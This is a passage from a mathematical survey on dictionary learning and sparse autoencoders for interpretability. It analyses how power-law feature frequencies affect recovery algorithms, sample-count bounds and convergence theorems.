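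The usage assumption lets the proof compare these sizes. The signal is of order S/M because p_i is. The frequencies in E₁ are also of order S/M, but each term contains at least one interference factor. E₂ and E₃ contain pair probabilities, which are of order S²/M². Arora and colleagues show that each error is at most a small constant times S/(M log M), so the signal dominates.

The theorem applies only when M is at most a constant times d, which rules out the million-atom example. A smaller example has d = 5,000, M = 10,000, S = 5 and coefficients of ±1, so every c_i is 1. For randomly oriented atoms, the typical interference is √(S/d), or about 0.032. Under uniform usage, every p_i is 0.0005, and the signal is also 0.0005. An atom that is in u but not in v contributes 0.0005 × 0.032 to E₁, about 3% of the signal. E₂ and E₃ together add about another 1%.

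### The same calculation under a power law

Now suppose the frequencies follow a power law with α = 1, so that p_i = 0.511/i, and the atoms fire independently. If u and v share only the rarest atom, the signal is 5.1 × 10^(−5). The table compares this signal with the contributions of the two most common atoms.

| Term in the expectation of Q | Uniform usage | Power law, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Signal from the shared atom | 5.0 × 10^(−4) | 5.1 × 10^(−5) |
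| E₁, if atom 1 is in u but not in v | 1.6 × 10^(−5) | 0.016 |
| E₁, if atom 1 is in neither | 5.0 × 10^(−7) | 5.1 × 10^(−4) |
| E₃, if atom 1 is in u and atom 2 is in v | 2.5 × 10^(−7) | 0.13 |

If u contains atom 1 and v contains atom 2, their joint contribution to E₃ is about 2,500 times the signal. It has the form a₁a₂ᵀ + a₂a₁ᵀ, which has two equal singular values, so step 4 rejects the pair. If u contains atom 1 and v contains no common atom, E₁ is about 300 times the signal, and z points roughly along a₁. The algorithm then records atom 1, or discards z if atom 1 is already on the list.

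Even a pair without any common atoms fails. Atom 1 still has a small inner product with u and another with v, and their product is typically S/d = 0.001. Because atom 1 is active in half of all samples, it contributes ten times as much as the shared atom. In general, atom i stands out against atom 1 only if

p_i > p₁ S/d,

which at α = 1 means a rank below about d/S. Here that is rank 1,000, so nine-tenths of the dictionary lies beyond the reach of the method. A lucky pair with unusually little interference could do somewhat better, but the other common atoms interfere as well.

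More samples would not help, since these errors are in the expected value of Q, not in its estimate. Lowering the threshold for σ₁ would not help either. Finding the common atoms first and subtracting them from the data could work, but it requires a new proof, because small errors in the common atoms would leave residues that are large compared with the signal from a rare atom.

### Steps that need equal frequencies and steps that do not

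The rest of the 2015 algorithm is much less sensitive to frequency. Given a roughly correct dictionary Â, it computes Âᵀy for each sample and sets the small entries to zero. This finds the right support with high probability because the atoms are incoherent and the coefficients have random signs. The argument applies to each support separately, so it holds however rare the atoms are.

The algorithm then moves each column towards its atom. The expected move for column i has an error term ε_i, which satisfies

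‖ε_i‖ ≤ ‖Â‖² max_j (p_ij/p_i).

The ratio p_ij/p_i is the probability that atom j is active when atom i is, so it never exceeds 1, even for a very rare atom i. The proof replaces this ratio with a cruder one, the largest pair probability divided by the smallest frequency, which is about 2,500 under the power law in the 10,000-atom example. The displayed bound is still too weak to prove convergence in that example, because atom 1 is active half the time. But for randomly oriented atoms that are active independently, ε_i itself is only about 0.01 when the columns are close to their atoms, so the uniform usage assumption is mostly a convenience of the proof at this step.

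The size of the move is proportional to p_i, and the algorithm uses the same learning rate for every column. A rate low enough for atom 1 makes the rarest atom converge 10,000 times more slowly. Giving each column its own rate, proportional to 1/p_i, would fix this, provided each round has enough samples containing the atom.

Clustering methods depend much more on equal frequencies. Agarwal and colleagues also link samples by their inner products, then take a linked pair, u and v, that shares a single atom and collect the samples linked to both. When atoms are equally frequent, at most a fraction S³/M of these samples lack the shared atom, which is 0.1% with a million atoms and S = 10. Suppose instead that the atoms follow a power law with α = 1 and fire independently, and that u and v share only the rarest one. A new sample is then far more likely to be linked to u through one common atom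 and to v through another than to contain the rare atom. By a rough calculation, the collected samples without the rare atom outnumber those with it by 200,000 to 1, so the group's top singular vector is a poor estimate of that atom.

The 2013 algorithm of Arora and colleagues tests three samples at a time and counts them as sharing an atom if at least NS/(10M) other samples have links to all three. In the million-atom example, this threshold is N × 10^(−6), and about 305,000 atoms are active in fewer samples than that. A lower threshold would include these atoms, but the current one already allows false matches. About 5.6% of all samples contain all three of atoms 1, 2 and 3, which is 56,000 times the threshold. Three samples that each contain a different one of these atoms would therefore pass the test even if they had no atom in common.

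The same algorithm also assumes uniformity in another step, where the assumption is easy to remove. It picks about M log² M linked pairs at random because, under uniform usage, each atom has a chance of order 1/M of being the only one that a random linked pair shares. For the rarest atom under the power law, that chance is less than one in a trillion. Going through every linked pair, as Agarwal and colleagues do, avoids this problem but takes more computation.

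The linear program in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* seems to have the opposite bias. Let Y be the matrix whose columns are the samples. For one sample r, the algorithm finds the vector w that minimizes the total absolute value of the entries of wᵀY, subject to wᵀr = 1. A solution that isolates atom j has an objective value of about N p_j divided by the size of atom j's coefficient in r. If all atoms are equally frequent, this value is lowest for the atom with the largest coefficient, but if frequencies differ, it tends to be lowest for the rarest atom in r. Common atoms are then recovered only from samples in which nothing much rarer is active. The restriction to M = d rules out superposition, but the method shows that rare atoms are not at a disadvantage in every algorithm.

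The uniqueness theorem in the same paper needs equal frequencies only because of how it is worded. It compares the true coefficients with any alternative in which no atom is active more often than the most common true atom. If three atoms have frequencies of 1%, 1% and 5%, replacing the first atom's coefficients with the sum of the first two atoms' coefficients, and adjusting the dictionary to match, gives a wrong factorisation in which that atom is active in about 2% of samples. This is below the 5% limit, so the theorem as worded would be false. Counting all the nonzero coefficients would still identify the true factorisation, because its frequencies add up to 7% and those of the wrong one to 8%.

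Barak and colleagues say their method can handle unequal moments, which they treat as atoms of different lengths, if the atoms are incoherent enough. The modified algorithm finds the longest atoms first and then gradually lowers its threshold. This removes the equality condition, but τ must still be small compared with the weakest atom's moment. With coefficients of ±1 in the million-atom example, the cross-moment of atoms 1 and 2 is 0.24, while the rarest atom's own moment is 7 × 10^(−7). The common atoms therefore obscure the rare one, as in the spectral method.

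### Usage assumptions in sparse autoencoder theory

Recent theorems about sparse autoencoders mostly describe the minimum of the expected loss and don't involve a sample count, so frequency matters in a different way. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) derives a closed-form solution and shows that, in general, the autoencoder may not fully recover the true features, because some shrink and others vanish. But under extreme sparsity, the optimal solution is unique and recovers all of them.

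Theories of this kind often describe sparsity by a single activation probability for all features. This is probably harmless in the extreme case where at most one atom is active at a time. The expected loss is then essentially a sum over atoms of each atom's reconstruction error multiplied by its frequency and its average squared coefficient. A dictionary that brings every error to zero minimises this sum whatever the frequencies are, as long as none is zero. When several atoms are active together and some error is unavoidable, the frequencies help determine which atoms it affects.

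A weaker assumption appears in Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, whose earlier title was *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They require only that every frequency stay below a common ceiling q:

p_i ≤ q for every i.

The frequencies need not be equal, and there is no lower limit. On this point a power law is acceptable.

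The problem is how low the ceiling q must be. Tang and colleagues replace the true loss with a simpler one that counts only the samples in which a single atom is active. They state that the two differ by at most M²q²C when q ≤ 1/M, where C is the largest possible squared error on a sample. Since the frequencies add up to S, this condition forces S ≤ 1. At q = 1/M the bound is C, which adds nothing because the loss already lies between 0 and C. The bound becomes informative only when most samples contain no active atom. A language model with ten active features per token violates the condition even if all its features are equally common, because M²q² is then S² = 100.

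The bound also seems to require that atoms fire roughly independently, but the listed assumptions on the representation don't include this. If two atoms always fire together, on 10% of samples, the simpler loss leaves them out because neither ever appears alone. The true loss can then be as high as 0.1C, but the bound allows the two losses to differ by only 0.04C.

Within its range, the simpler loss weights each atom's error by the probability that the atom fires alone times its average squared coefficient, so unequal frequencies affect the weights. Tang and colleagues prove that, for any positive weights, the loss is zero exactly when the autoencoder reconstructs every atom correctly. Zero loss does not guarantee recovery, though. When there are more latents than atoms, many solutions reach it, and some contain none of the true atoms.

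Training may also stop before the loss reaches zero. One of their examples has two atoms at right angles and two latents. One latent fires for both atoms and reconstructs each as their average, while the other is dead. With equal weights, this is a stationary point that loses half of the data's squared length. If the second atom has a thousandth of the first one's weight, this merged solution is no longer stationary. But at another stationary point, the first latent matches the common atom perfectly, the second is still dead, and the rare atom is missing. The loss there is 0.1% of the data's squared length.

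## Counting the samples that a rare atom needs

The spectral and clustering methods above miss rare atoms even with unlimited data. With limited data, an atom may also never appear in the samples, and then no method can recover it. Every recovery theorem therefore needs at least enough samples for every atom to appear, and this number depends only on the firing frequencies.

### Seeing every atom at least once

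An atom with firing frequency p is absent from one random sample with probability 1 − p, and from N independent samples with probability

(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN).

In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) use the same formula for sparse autoencoders, with N as the number of distinct activations in the training data. Many training runs store a set of activations and go through it several times. The repeated passes give the autoencoder more chances to fit the atoms in the set, but they cannot add an atom that is missing.

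A union bound extends the formula to the whole dictionary. The chance that at least one atom is absent is at most the sum of the M individual chances, and none of these exceeds e^(−p_min N), where p_min is the frequency of the rarest atom. The sum is therefore at most M e^(−p_min N), which is no larger than δ once

N ≥ ln(M/δ)/p_min.

Since δ only appears inside the logarithm, ln(M)/p_min is a good rule of thumb. No method can do much better, because it takes 3/p_min samples to have a 95% chance of seeing the rarest atom at least once.

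Under uniform usage p_min is S/M, and the rule becomes (M/S) ln M. This is the answer to a version of the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many packets a collector must buy to own all M coupons. If each packet holds one random coupon, the average is about M ln M, because the last few coupons take a long time to turn up. A sample with S active atoms is like a packet with S coupons, so the count is divided by S. In *On the Minimax Risk of Dictionary Learning*, Jung, Eldar and Görtz (2015) described this as the only earlier limit they knew of that applies to every dictionary-learning method.

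In the million-atom example, atom i fires with probability p_i = 0.695/i, so the rarest atom fires with probability 6.95 × 10^(−7). From here on, each nonzero coefficient in the example is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The rule of thumb gives 1.4 million tokens under uniform usage and 20 million under the power law. At those counts, an average of one atom is still unseen in the uniform dictionary, compared with 0.06 in the power-law dictionary, where most atoms are more common than the rarest.

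### How many different atoms N samples contain

Most of the atoms turn up long before the last one does. The expected number of different atoms in N samples is

K(N) = Σ (1 − (1 − p_i)^N).

Gnedin, Hansen and Pitman (2007), in *Notes on the occupancy problem with infinitely many boxes*, study this sum for balls thrown into boxes with unequal probabilities. Each ball lands in one box, whereas a sample contains several atoms, but the expected number depends only on the individual frequencies, so the result carries over. If p_i = C i^(−α) with α above 1 and the dictionary is very large, then

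K(N) ≈ Γ(1 − 1/α) (CN)^(1/α),

where Γ is the gamma function. The power 1/α has a simple explanation. An atom has probably appeared once p_i N exceeds 1, which holds for ranks up to (CN)^(1/α). Finding twice as many atoms therefore takes 2^α times as many samples. With ten times the data, an analyst sees 6.8 times as many atoms at α = 1.2 and only 3.2 times as many at α = 2. The growth slows further once most of a finite dictionary has appeared.

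At α = 1, the frequencies of an infinite dictionary would sum to infinity, so the size of the dictionary matters. The table shows the expected counts for the million-atom example.

| Tokens | Atoms seen, uniform usage | Atoms seen, α = 1 | Of these, seen exactly once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 95,200 | 37,500 | 30,600 |
| 100,000 | 632,000 | 217,000 | 150,000 |
| 1 million | 999,955 | 763,000 | 262,000 |
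| 10 million | 1,000,000 | 999,890 | 850 |

An analyst can also use the last column to estimate how much is still missing. Gnedin and colleagues show that the total frequency of the unseen atoms is, on average, about the number of atoms seen exactly once, divided by N. After a million tokens, nearly a quarter of the dictionary has not appeared, but by this estimate those atoms account for only 0.26 of the ten firings per token, or 2.6%.

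### Averaging the samples that contain an atom

One appearance is rarely enough to estimate an atom's direction, because other atoms are active in the same sample. To see how many appearances it takes, suppose that someone tells the analyst which n samples contain atom a, and with which sign. After flipping the negative ones, each of these samples has the form

y = c a + r,

where c is the strength of the atom's coefficient and r is everything else. Let r have mean zero and an average squared length, or energy, of E. The average of the n samples, divided by c, is a plus an error. The remainders are independent, so the expected squared length of that error is

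E/(c² n).

In the million-atom example, a sample that contains the atom has about nine other active atoms. These all have the same strength as a and have random signs, so E = 9c² and the squared error is 9/n. An error of 10% of the atom's length is a squared error of 0.01, which requires 900 firings. The rarest atom fires 900 times after 1.3 × 10^9 tokens, compared with 9 × 10^7 under uniform usage.

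Chance variation adds little to this. Of the million atoms, the one that happens to fire least would probably fire about 780 times in 1.3 billion tokens, which gives an error of about 11%. The logarithm in the coupon-collector count matters much less when every atom has to appear hundreds of times.

Interpretability research commonly uses looser standards, which require much less data. In high dimensions, the error is nearly orthogonal to the atom, so the cosine between the estimate and the atom after n firings is about 1/√(1 + 9/n). The cosine reaches 0.9 at 38 firings, or 55 million tokens for the rarest atom, whereas an error of 10% corresponds to a cosine of 0.995.

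The figure of 900 firings comes from treating everything except the atom a as noise. Unlike the count for seeing every atom, it is not a minimum for all methods. If the analyst already knew the other nine atoms exactly, subtracting them from a single noiseless sample would leave only a. A method that learns the common atoms accurately and subtracts them could therefore need far fewer firings.

### Comparison with actual training runs

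In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released more than 400 sparse autoencoders for the Gemma 2 language models. They trained those with 16,400 latents on 4 billion tokens, those with a million on 16 billion, and the rest on 8 billion. In 8 billion tokens, the rarest atom of the million-atom example fires about 5,600 times, which is enough for averaging to reach an error of 4%. If language models resemble this example, these autoencoders had enough data.

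The conclusion depends heavily on M. With a billion atoms and the same S and α, the constant in p_i falls to 0.469 and the rarest atom has a frequency of 4.7 × 10^(−10). It fires about four times in 8 billion tokens.

| | 10^6 atoms, uniform | 10^6 atoms, α = 1 | 10^9 atoms, uniform | 10^9 atoms, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens to see every atom | 1.4 × 10^6 | 2.0 × 10^7 | 2.1 × 10^9 | 4.4 × 10^10 |
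| Tokens for 38 firings of the rarest | 3.8 × 10^6 | 5.5 × 10^7 | 3.8 × 10^9 | 8.2 × 10^10 |
| Tokens for 900 firings of the rarest | 9.0 × 10^7 | 1.3 × 10^9 | 9.0 × 10^10 | 1.9 × 10^12 |
| Firings of the rarest in 8 × 10^9 tokens | 80,000 | 5,600 | 80 | 4 |

With a billion atoms under the power law, 8 billion tokens would leave about 4.3 million atoms unseen, and only the most common 4.2 million would fire 900 times. The 1.9 trillion tokens in the last column are on the scale of the text used to train a language model, in line with the warning by Bricken and colleagues.

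Nobody knows whether a billion features is a realistic number, but geometry does not rule it out. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features in a model the size of Gemma-2-2b would overlap about as much as the 16,384 atoms in their benchmark. The benchmark does not test a shortage of samples, because they recommend 200 million training samples, in which even an atom with the lowest base frequency would fire about 100,000 times, ignoring the feature hierarchy.

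Reconstruction quality is a poor guide to whether a data set is large enough for rare atoms. Koriagin and colleagues trained autoencoders on Llama-3.1 8B with a fixed number of training steps and varied only the number of distinct activations. With the largest training budget, the explained variance came within 0.005 of its best value at 20 million activations for 16,000 latents and 160 million for 128,000. They therefore recommend storing that many activations and replaying them. This is sensible for reconstruction, but in the million-atom example, the rarest 69,000 atoms together account for only 0.5% of the variance, so an autoencoder could miss all of them and still come within 0.005 of the best explained variance.

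The same gap appears when researchers compare the learned latents. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that an autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens recovers much of the functional behaviour of one trained on 500 million, but that autoencoders learn reproducible features more reliably when trained on more tokens. In the million-atom example, about 6,000 atoms are absent from 5 million tokens, and the rarest atom fires about 350 times in 500 million.

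Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, report an even larger saving. Their method used about 6 million tokens to match Gemma Scope autoencoders that had 524,000 latents and were trained on 8 billion tokens. The comparison was on sparse probing, which tests how well a few latents detect labelled concepts. Labelled concepts are probably among the more common ones, since someone had to collect examples of them. In the million-atom example, the atom at rank 524,000 would fire about eight times in 6 million tokens, and only the first 4,600 atoms would fire 900 times. The result is good evidence that training can use data more efficiently, but not that 6 million tokens are enough for half a million atoms.

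### Minimax lower bounds and the most common atom

A minimax lower bound limits how small an error any method, even one too slow to run, can guarantee for the worst-case dictionary. Jung and colleagues derive such bounds on the squared error summed over all M atoms, for samples with noise of variance σ² in each of the d dimensions.

Their proof starts with a finite set of dictionaries that are far enough apart for an accurate estimate to identify the right one. It then shows that N noisy samples carry too little information to do this reliably, even for a learner who knows all the coefficients. For large N, the resulting bound is approximately

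total squared error ≥ σ² M d/(3,200 N ‖Σ‖),

where ‖Σ‖ is the largest eigenvalue of the coefficients' covariance matrix.

The bound depends on frequency only through p₁, the frequency of the most common atom. If the signs are random and every coefficient has strength c, the covariance matrix is diagonal with entries p_i c², so ‖Σ‖ = p₁c². In the million-atom example, going from uniform usage to the power law raises p₁ from 10^(−5) to 0.695, which makes the bound 69,500 times weaker. The bound still holds, but it gives almost no information about rare atoms.

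Least squares shows what a better bound should look like. If the learner knows the coefficients, the squared error for atom i is about dσ²/(N p_i c²). This is the averaging formula again, with n = N p_i firings and with noise as the only remaining source of error. Summed over the dictionary, it becomes

(dσ²/(N c²)) Σ 1/p_i.

Because the frequencies add up to S, the sum Σ 1/p_i is at least M²/S, with equality only when all atoms are equally common. Uniform usage is therefore the easiest case by this measure. In the million-atom example, the power law makes the total error 7.2 times larger than it would be under uniform usage.

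For uniform supports, Jung and colleagues simplify their bound to order M²/(N·SNR), where SNR is the ratio of signal energy to noise energy. Even in this case, the constant is too small for the bound to be a practical guide. At an SNR of 1 in the million-atom example, the bound requires only 62,500 tokens for an average squared error of 0.01 per atom, but more than half of the atoms never appear in a sample of that size.

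In *Performance Limits of Dictionary Learning for Sparse Coding*, Jung, Eldar and Görtz (2014) had already proved a similar bound for a learner who knows the supports but not the values of the coefficients. Their bound also assumes uniform supports and requires at least 192 S (9 + 2 ln(M/S)) dimensions. That is about 61,000 in the million-atom example, whereas Llama-3.1 8B has 4,096.

The 2015 paper also bounds the error of a simple averaging method when the dictionary is square and close to a known one, and the coefficients are ±1. The method thresholds each sample to estimate its coefficients, then averages the samples assigned to each atom. Its total squared error is at most about 4(M²/N)(1/SNR + 1). Without noise, this is 4M/N per atom, within a factor of about four of the averaging calculation above. The method divides every atom's sum by the same expected count, NS/M, so under a power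 law it would have to use each atom's own count instead.

### What the averaging count leaves out

In practice, the analyst must also identify which samples contain the atom, and this takes more care when the atom is rare, even if its direction is already known. Suppose the analyst counts the atom as present when a sample's inner product with it is above 0.5 or below −0.5. In a sample without the atom, the ten active atoms produce an inner product with a typical size of √(10/d). With d = 768, the inner product crosses the threshold in about 12 of every million such samples, 17 times as often as the rarest atom fires. A threshold of 0.75 removes nearly all of these false positives and loses only about 1% of the true firings. With d = 4,096, either threshold works. Finding the direction in the first place is much harder, so convergence theorems for complete algorithms usually require more samples.

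The number of samples needed rises quickly as coefficients weaken. An atom half as strong as the others needs four times as many firings, which for the rarest atom means 5.2 billion tokens. At a tenth of the strength, the rarest atom needs 130 billion. The number can rise even faster if noise dominates and the learner does not know the coefficients' values. For Gaussian coefficients and very low SNR, Jung and colleagues prove a bound proportional to 1/SNR² instead of 1/SNR, so halving the strength of all coefficients multiplies the bound by 16.

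The activations probably also contain parts that do not come from sparse atoms. The best autoencoder that Koriagin and colleagues trained in their main experiments left 28% of the variance unexplained. If all of that were noise, the 900 firings would become about 1,300. This is probably too pessimistic, since some of the unexplained variance must come from atoms that the autoencoder did not learn. When M is very large, the distinction between noise and unlearned atoms matters less, because very rare atoms behave much like noise when a method tries to estimate the others. With a billion atoms, those that fire fewer than 38 times in 8 billion tokens still account for 11% of all firings.

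Correlation between neighbouring tokens is a more serious problem for rare atoms, which tend to fire in bursts. Suppose an atom fires b times in each document that contains it, and let ρ be the correlation between the remainders r at two of those firings. The squared error of the average then grows by a factor of

1 + (b − 1)ρ.

With b = 50 and ρ = 0.1, the factor is 5.9. The rarest atom then needs about 5,300 firings, or 7.6 billion tokens, which is almost all of a typical Gemma Scope training set. If all firings came in bursts of 50, seeing every atom at least once would take about a billion tokens instead of 20 million. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled activations within groups of about a million. They suspected that a perfect shuffle would not improve the results much, but had not tested this.

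Averaging also relies on the other atoms cancelling out, which random signs guarantee. If all coefficients are positive, their contributions have a nonzero mean and don't cancel. Subtracting the mean of all samples solves this if the atoms fire independently. But if atom j is active in half of the samples that contain atom a, is equally strong, and hardly ever occurs elsewhere, the average converges to a + 0.5a_j. The error then stays at about 50% however many samples the analyst collects.

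### When more data would help

Whether an atom can be recovered in practice depends first on p_i N, the number of times it is expected to fire in the data. If this is below about three, the atom has a real chance of being absent. Between three and about 40, it is probably present, but averaging cannot determine its direction even to a cosine of 0.9. For 8 billion tokens, 40 firings correspond to a frequency of 5 × 10^(−9). An atom that fires much less often than this cannot be recovered unless the method can remove nearly everything else from the few samples that contain it.

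More data solves this problem if it comes from new documents. Replaying old activations does not solve it. Rare latents receive few gradient updates, so replay can still help when an atom is in the data but training has not yet fitted it. Koriagin and colleagues found that extra passes over a small set did not make up for its lack of variety.

Some failures remain at any sample size, even when no two atoms always fire together. Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan construct a case in which every pair of atoms occurs together in some samples, yet the data do not determine the dictionary. An autoencoder may also use its latents to fit another feature more closely instead of learning the rare atom. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* gives an example with points on a circle, which represent a single feature that varies continuously. An autoencoder given more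 latents places them around the circle, each covering a smaller arc. If this lowers the loss more than fitting a rare atom would, it will still do so with more samples at the same frequencies.

Choosing different text can require fewer samples than collecting more of the same. If an atom fires only in Python code, and Python makes up 1% of the original data, the atom is 100 times as frequent in Python-only text. For an atom as rare as the rarest one in the million-atom example, 13 million tokens of Python would contain as many firings as 1.3 billion tokens of mixed text. Koriagin and colleagues trained autoencoders on Python alone and on mathematical text alone, and reconstruction levelled off at 40 million and 80 million different activations respectively, so data sets of this size are practical. The drawback is that any atom active throughout Python code is now present in nearly every sample,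 which makes it hard to distinguish from a constant offset.

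## Guarantees for atoms used with unequal probability

Choosing the text can make one group of atoms more common, but it cannot make all atoms equally common, so a theorem for language models has to let each atom have its own frequency. Simon Ruetz and Karin Schnass developed such a theory mainly in two papers. *Submatrices with non-uniformly selected random supports and insights into sparse approximation* (2020) takes the dictionary as known and works out when an algorithm can tell which atoms are active. *Convergence of alternating minimisation algorithms for dictionary learning* (2023) proves that two popular algorithms can learn the dictionary. Ruetz and Schnass knew of no earlier dictionary-learning theorem that did not assume a nearly uniform distribution of supports, although Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan had already allowed arbitrary supports in part of the data.

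### Poisson sampling and rejective sampling

In *Poisson sampling*, each atom i is active with probability q_i, independently of the others, and the support is the set of active atoms. The q_i add up to S, so S atoms are active on average. An atom's firing frequency p_i equals q_i.

*Rejective sampling* flips the same switches but starts over unless exactly S of them are on. Hájek introduced the method in survey statistics in 1964, according to *Approximation of rejective sampling inclusion probabilities and application to high order correlations* (2012). If all the q_i are equal, every set of S atoms is equally likely, which is the model of Agarwal and colleagues.

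Throwing away supports of the wrong size changes how often each atom appears. Suppose there are four atoms, S = 2, and their switches are on with probabilities 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Exactly two are on in 43% of draws, and among those draws the frequencies are as follows.

| Atom | q_i | p_i under rejective sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.862 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.658 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.342 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.138 |

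Atom 1 was originally four times as common as atom 4, but it is 6.3 times as common among the accepted supports. The atoms are also no longer independent, because each accepted support contains exactly two of them. Atoms 1 and 2 occur together in 53.5% of the accepted supports, compared with 56.7% for independent atoms with the same frequencies.

These effects are large only in small examples. *Bounds for matrices of inclusion probabilities in rejective sampling* (Ruetz and Schnass, 2022) proves that p_i/q_i always lies between 1 − max q_j and 2. In the million-atom example with α = 1, p_i and q_i differ by less than 3%.

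The proofs first replace rejective sampling with Poisson sampling, which is much easier to analyse because it selects each atom independently. They consider failures that persist when atoms are added to the support, such as a set of active atoms that are hard to tell apart. A Poisson draw contains at least S atoms with probability at least one half, so such a failure is at most twice as likely under rejective sampling as under Poisson sampling.

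### Frequent atoms must be more incoherent

Let A_I be the matrix whose columns are the atoms in the support I. If these atoms were orthogonal, A_IᵀA_I would be the identity matrix, so ‖A_IᵀA_I − I‖ measures how much they overlap. When this norm is well below 1, the sample determines its S coefficients stably.

The 2020 bound limits how often a random support overlaps badly. Let H = AᵀA − I, which contains the inner products between different atoms, and let W be the diagonal matrix with entries √q_i. For every r ≥ 2e²‖WHW‖,

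P(‖A_IᵀA_I − I‖ ≥ r) ≤ 216 M exp(−min{r²/(4e²h²), r√d/(2μ)}),

where μ/√d is the largest inner product in the dictionary and

h² = max_i Σ_{j≠i} q_j ⟨a_i, a_j⟩².

If the coefficients are ±1, the sum in h² is close to the average squared interference that the other atoms cause along a_i. Atom j contributes its frequency times its squared inner product with a_i. In the million-atom example, the most common atom therefore contributes a million times as much as the rarest one at the same angle to a_i. Ruetz and Schnass conclude that the more often an atom occurs, the less coherent it should be with all the others. Rare atoms may overlap more, but the second term in the minimum limits every inner product regardless of frequency.

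This trade-off carries over to algorithms that search for the support. The simplest is *thresholding*, which picks the S atoms with the largest absolute inner products with the sample. If all coefficients have the same size and random signs, it finds the right support with probability at least 1 − ε when

μ²/d ≤ 1/(8 ln(4M/ε)) and h² ≤ 1/(8e² ln(4M/ε)).

Frequencies can be anything from 0 to 1. For a million randomly oriented atoms, S = 10 and ε = 0.01, the condition on h² requires about 12,000 dimensions under uniform usage and about 30,000 under the power law. More are needed under the power law because some atom will lie unusually close to atom 1, which is active most of the time. Llama-3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions, so it fails the condition in both cases. Thresholding may well work in Llama anyway, since the constants come from a worst-case argument.

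An experiment with images suggests that the weighted quantities matter in practice. Ruetz and Schnass took 1,000 patches of 64 × 64 pixels from a photograph and reconstructed each from 512 measurements instead of 4,096. They compared two sets of measurements, using wavelets as the dictionary. The second set had a lower h than the first (0.84 against 3.80) and a third of the mean squared error (0.06 against 0.18), even though its higher coherence (0.98 against 0.89) makes it the worse choice under the classical theory. Both values of h are far above what the theorems allow, so the experiment supports using h to rank dictionaries but doesn't test the guarantee.

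Known frequencies can also improve the search. Instead of taking inner products with the atoms, thresholding can use the columns of

(A P Aᵀ)⁻¹ A, rescaled,

where P is the diagonal matrix of the q_i. With coefficients of ±1, A P Aᵀ is essentially the covariance matrix of the data, so this correction suppresses the directions in which common atoms cause most of the interference. It improved thresholding in the authors' numerical tests. The encoder of a sparse autoencoder could in principle learn a similar correction.

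### The 2023 convergence theorem

The 2023 theorem is about learning A itself. Each sample is a noiseless linear combination of exactly S atoms, and the support is drawn by rejective sampling with every q_i at most 1/6. The coefficient of an active atom is c_i σ_i, where σ_i is +1 or −1 with equal probability and c_i lies between c_min and c_max. The c_i are independent and identically distributed. The ratio c_min/c_max is denoted by γ.

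The algorithms start from a guess Â with M columns. Each round uses a new batch of samples and goes as follows:

1. For each sample, find a support by thresholding with Â, then fit the S coefficients by least squares.
2. Keep the estimated coefficients X̂ fixed and update the dictionary.
3. Rescale every column to length 1.

The two algorithms differ in step 2. The *Method of Optimal Directions* (MOD) solves for the dictionary that fits the batch best, which is YX̂ᵀ(X̂X̂ᵀ)⁻¹, where Y contains the samples. *Online Dictionary Learning* (ODL) takes a single gradient step instead. Its step size for column i is one divided by the sum of that column's squared coefficients, so rarely active columns take larger steps. The 2015 algorithm of Arora and colleagues lacked such a correction and would learn rare atoms very slowly.

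Both methods usually find the support in more elaborate ways than thresholding. Ruetz, in his doctoral thesis *Compressed Sensing and Dictionary Learning with non-uniform support distribution*, argues that these alternatives lose their advantage when the dictionary is only roughly right. In his simulations, thresholding was also better at avoiding false solutions.

The theorem measures the distance from Â to the true dictionary as

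D = max{‖(Â − A)W‖, max_i ‖â_i − a_i‖},

where W now contains √p_i instead of √q_i. The second part is the largest error in any single atom, and it gives rare atoms the same weight as common ones. The first part is large when the errors of many atoms line up. If the coefficients are ±1, its square is the average squared error that the wrong dictionary causes in the worst direction.

For a target accuracy δ, one round gives, with high probability,

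D_new ≤ D/2 + δ/4,

provided that the starting distance is at most γ/(C L). Here C is a constant no larger than 42 and L is a logarithm of order log M, with some extra terms for S, δ and the rarest atom. As long as D is above δ, each round shrinks it by at least a quarter. Getting from 0.07 to 0.001 takes at most 15 rounds.

Ignoring constants, the starting distance can be as large as 1/log M, which for a million atoms is 0.07, or an angle of about 4 degrees. An earlier theorem for MOD under uniform usage required a distance of order 1/S², which is 0.01 when S = 10. Alternatively, the starting columns can be almost at right angles to their atoms if each matches its own atom better than any other by a factor of order log M and the starting dictionary is incoherent enough.

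Accuracy is limited even with unlimited data. Some rare supports contain atoms that overlap too much for any method to separate, and samples with these supports slightly disturb every update. The problem disappears if 2Sμ/√d < 1, since all supports of S atoms are then well behaved. For S = 10, this means that no two atoms can have an inner product above 0.05, which a million randomly oriented atoms satisfy only in about 20,000 dimensions or more.

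### Why the update points at the true atoms

The main calculation concerns the average of y x̂_i over the batch, which both algorithms use to update column i. Assume that thresholding found the right supports. Because the signs are random, the coefficients of two different atoms cancel on average, and the expected value is approximately

p_i b s_i a_i + Σ_{j≠i} p_ij b ⟨a_j, â_i⟩ a_j.

Here b is the average squared size of a coefficient, s_i is the inner product of a_i and â_i, and p_ij is the pair probability defined earlier. The first term points exactly along the true atom, but its length is proportional to p_i. Rescaling the column to length 1 therefore amounts to dividing by p_i, which turns the expression into

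a_i + Σ_{j≠i} (p_ij/p_i) (⟨a_j, â_i⟩/s_i) a_j.

Rejective sampling never makes two atoms occur together more often than they would if they were independent, so p_ij/p_i is at most p_j. This bound depends on the frequency of the interfering atom j, but not on that of the rare atom i. If atom 1 fires on 69.5% of samples and its inner product with â_i is 1/64, a typical value in 4,096 dimensions, it adds an error of about 0.011 to column i, whether atom i fires on one token in a hundred or one in a million.

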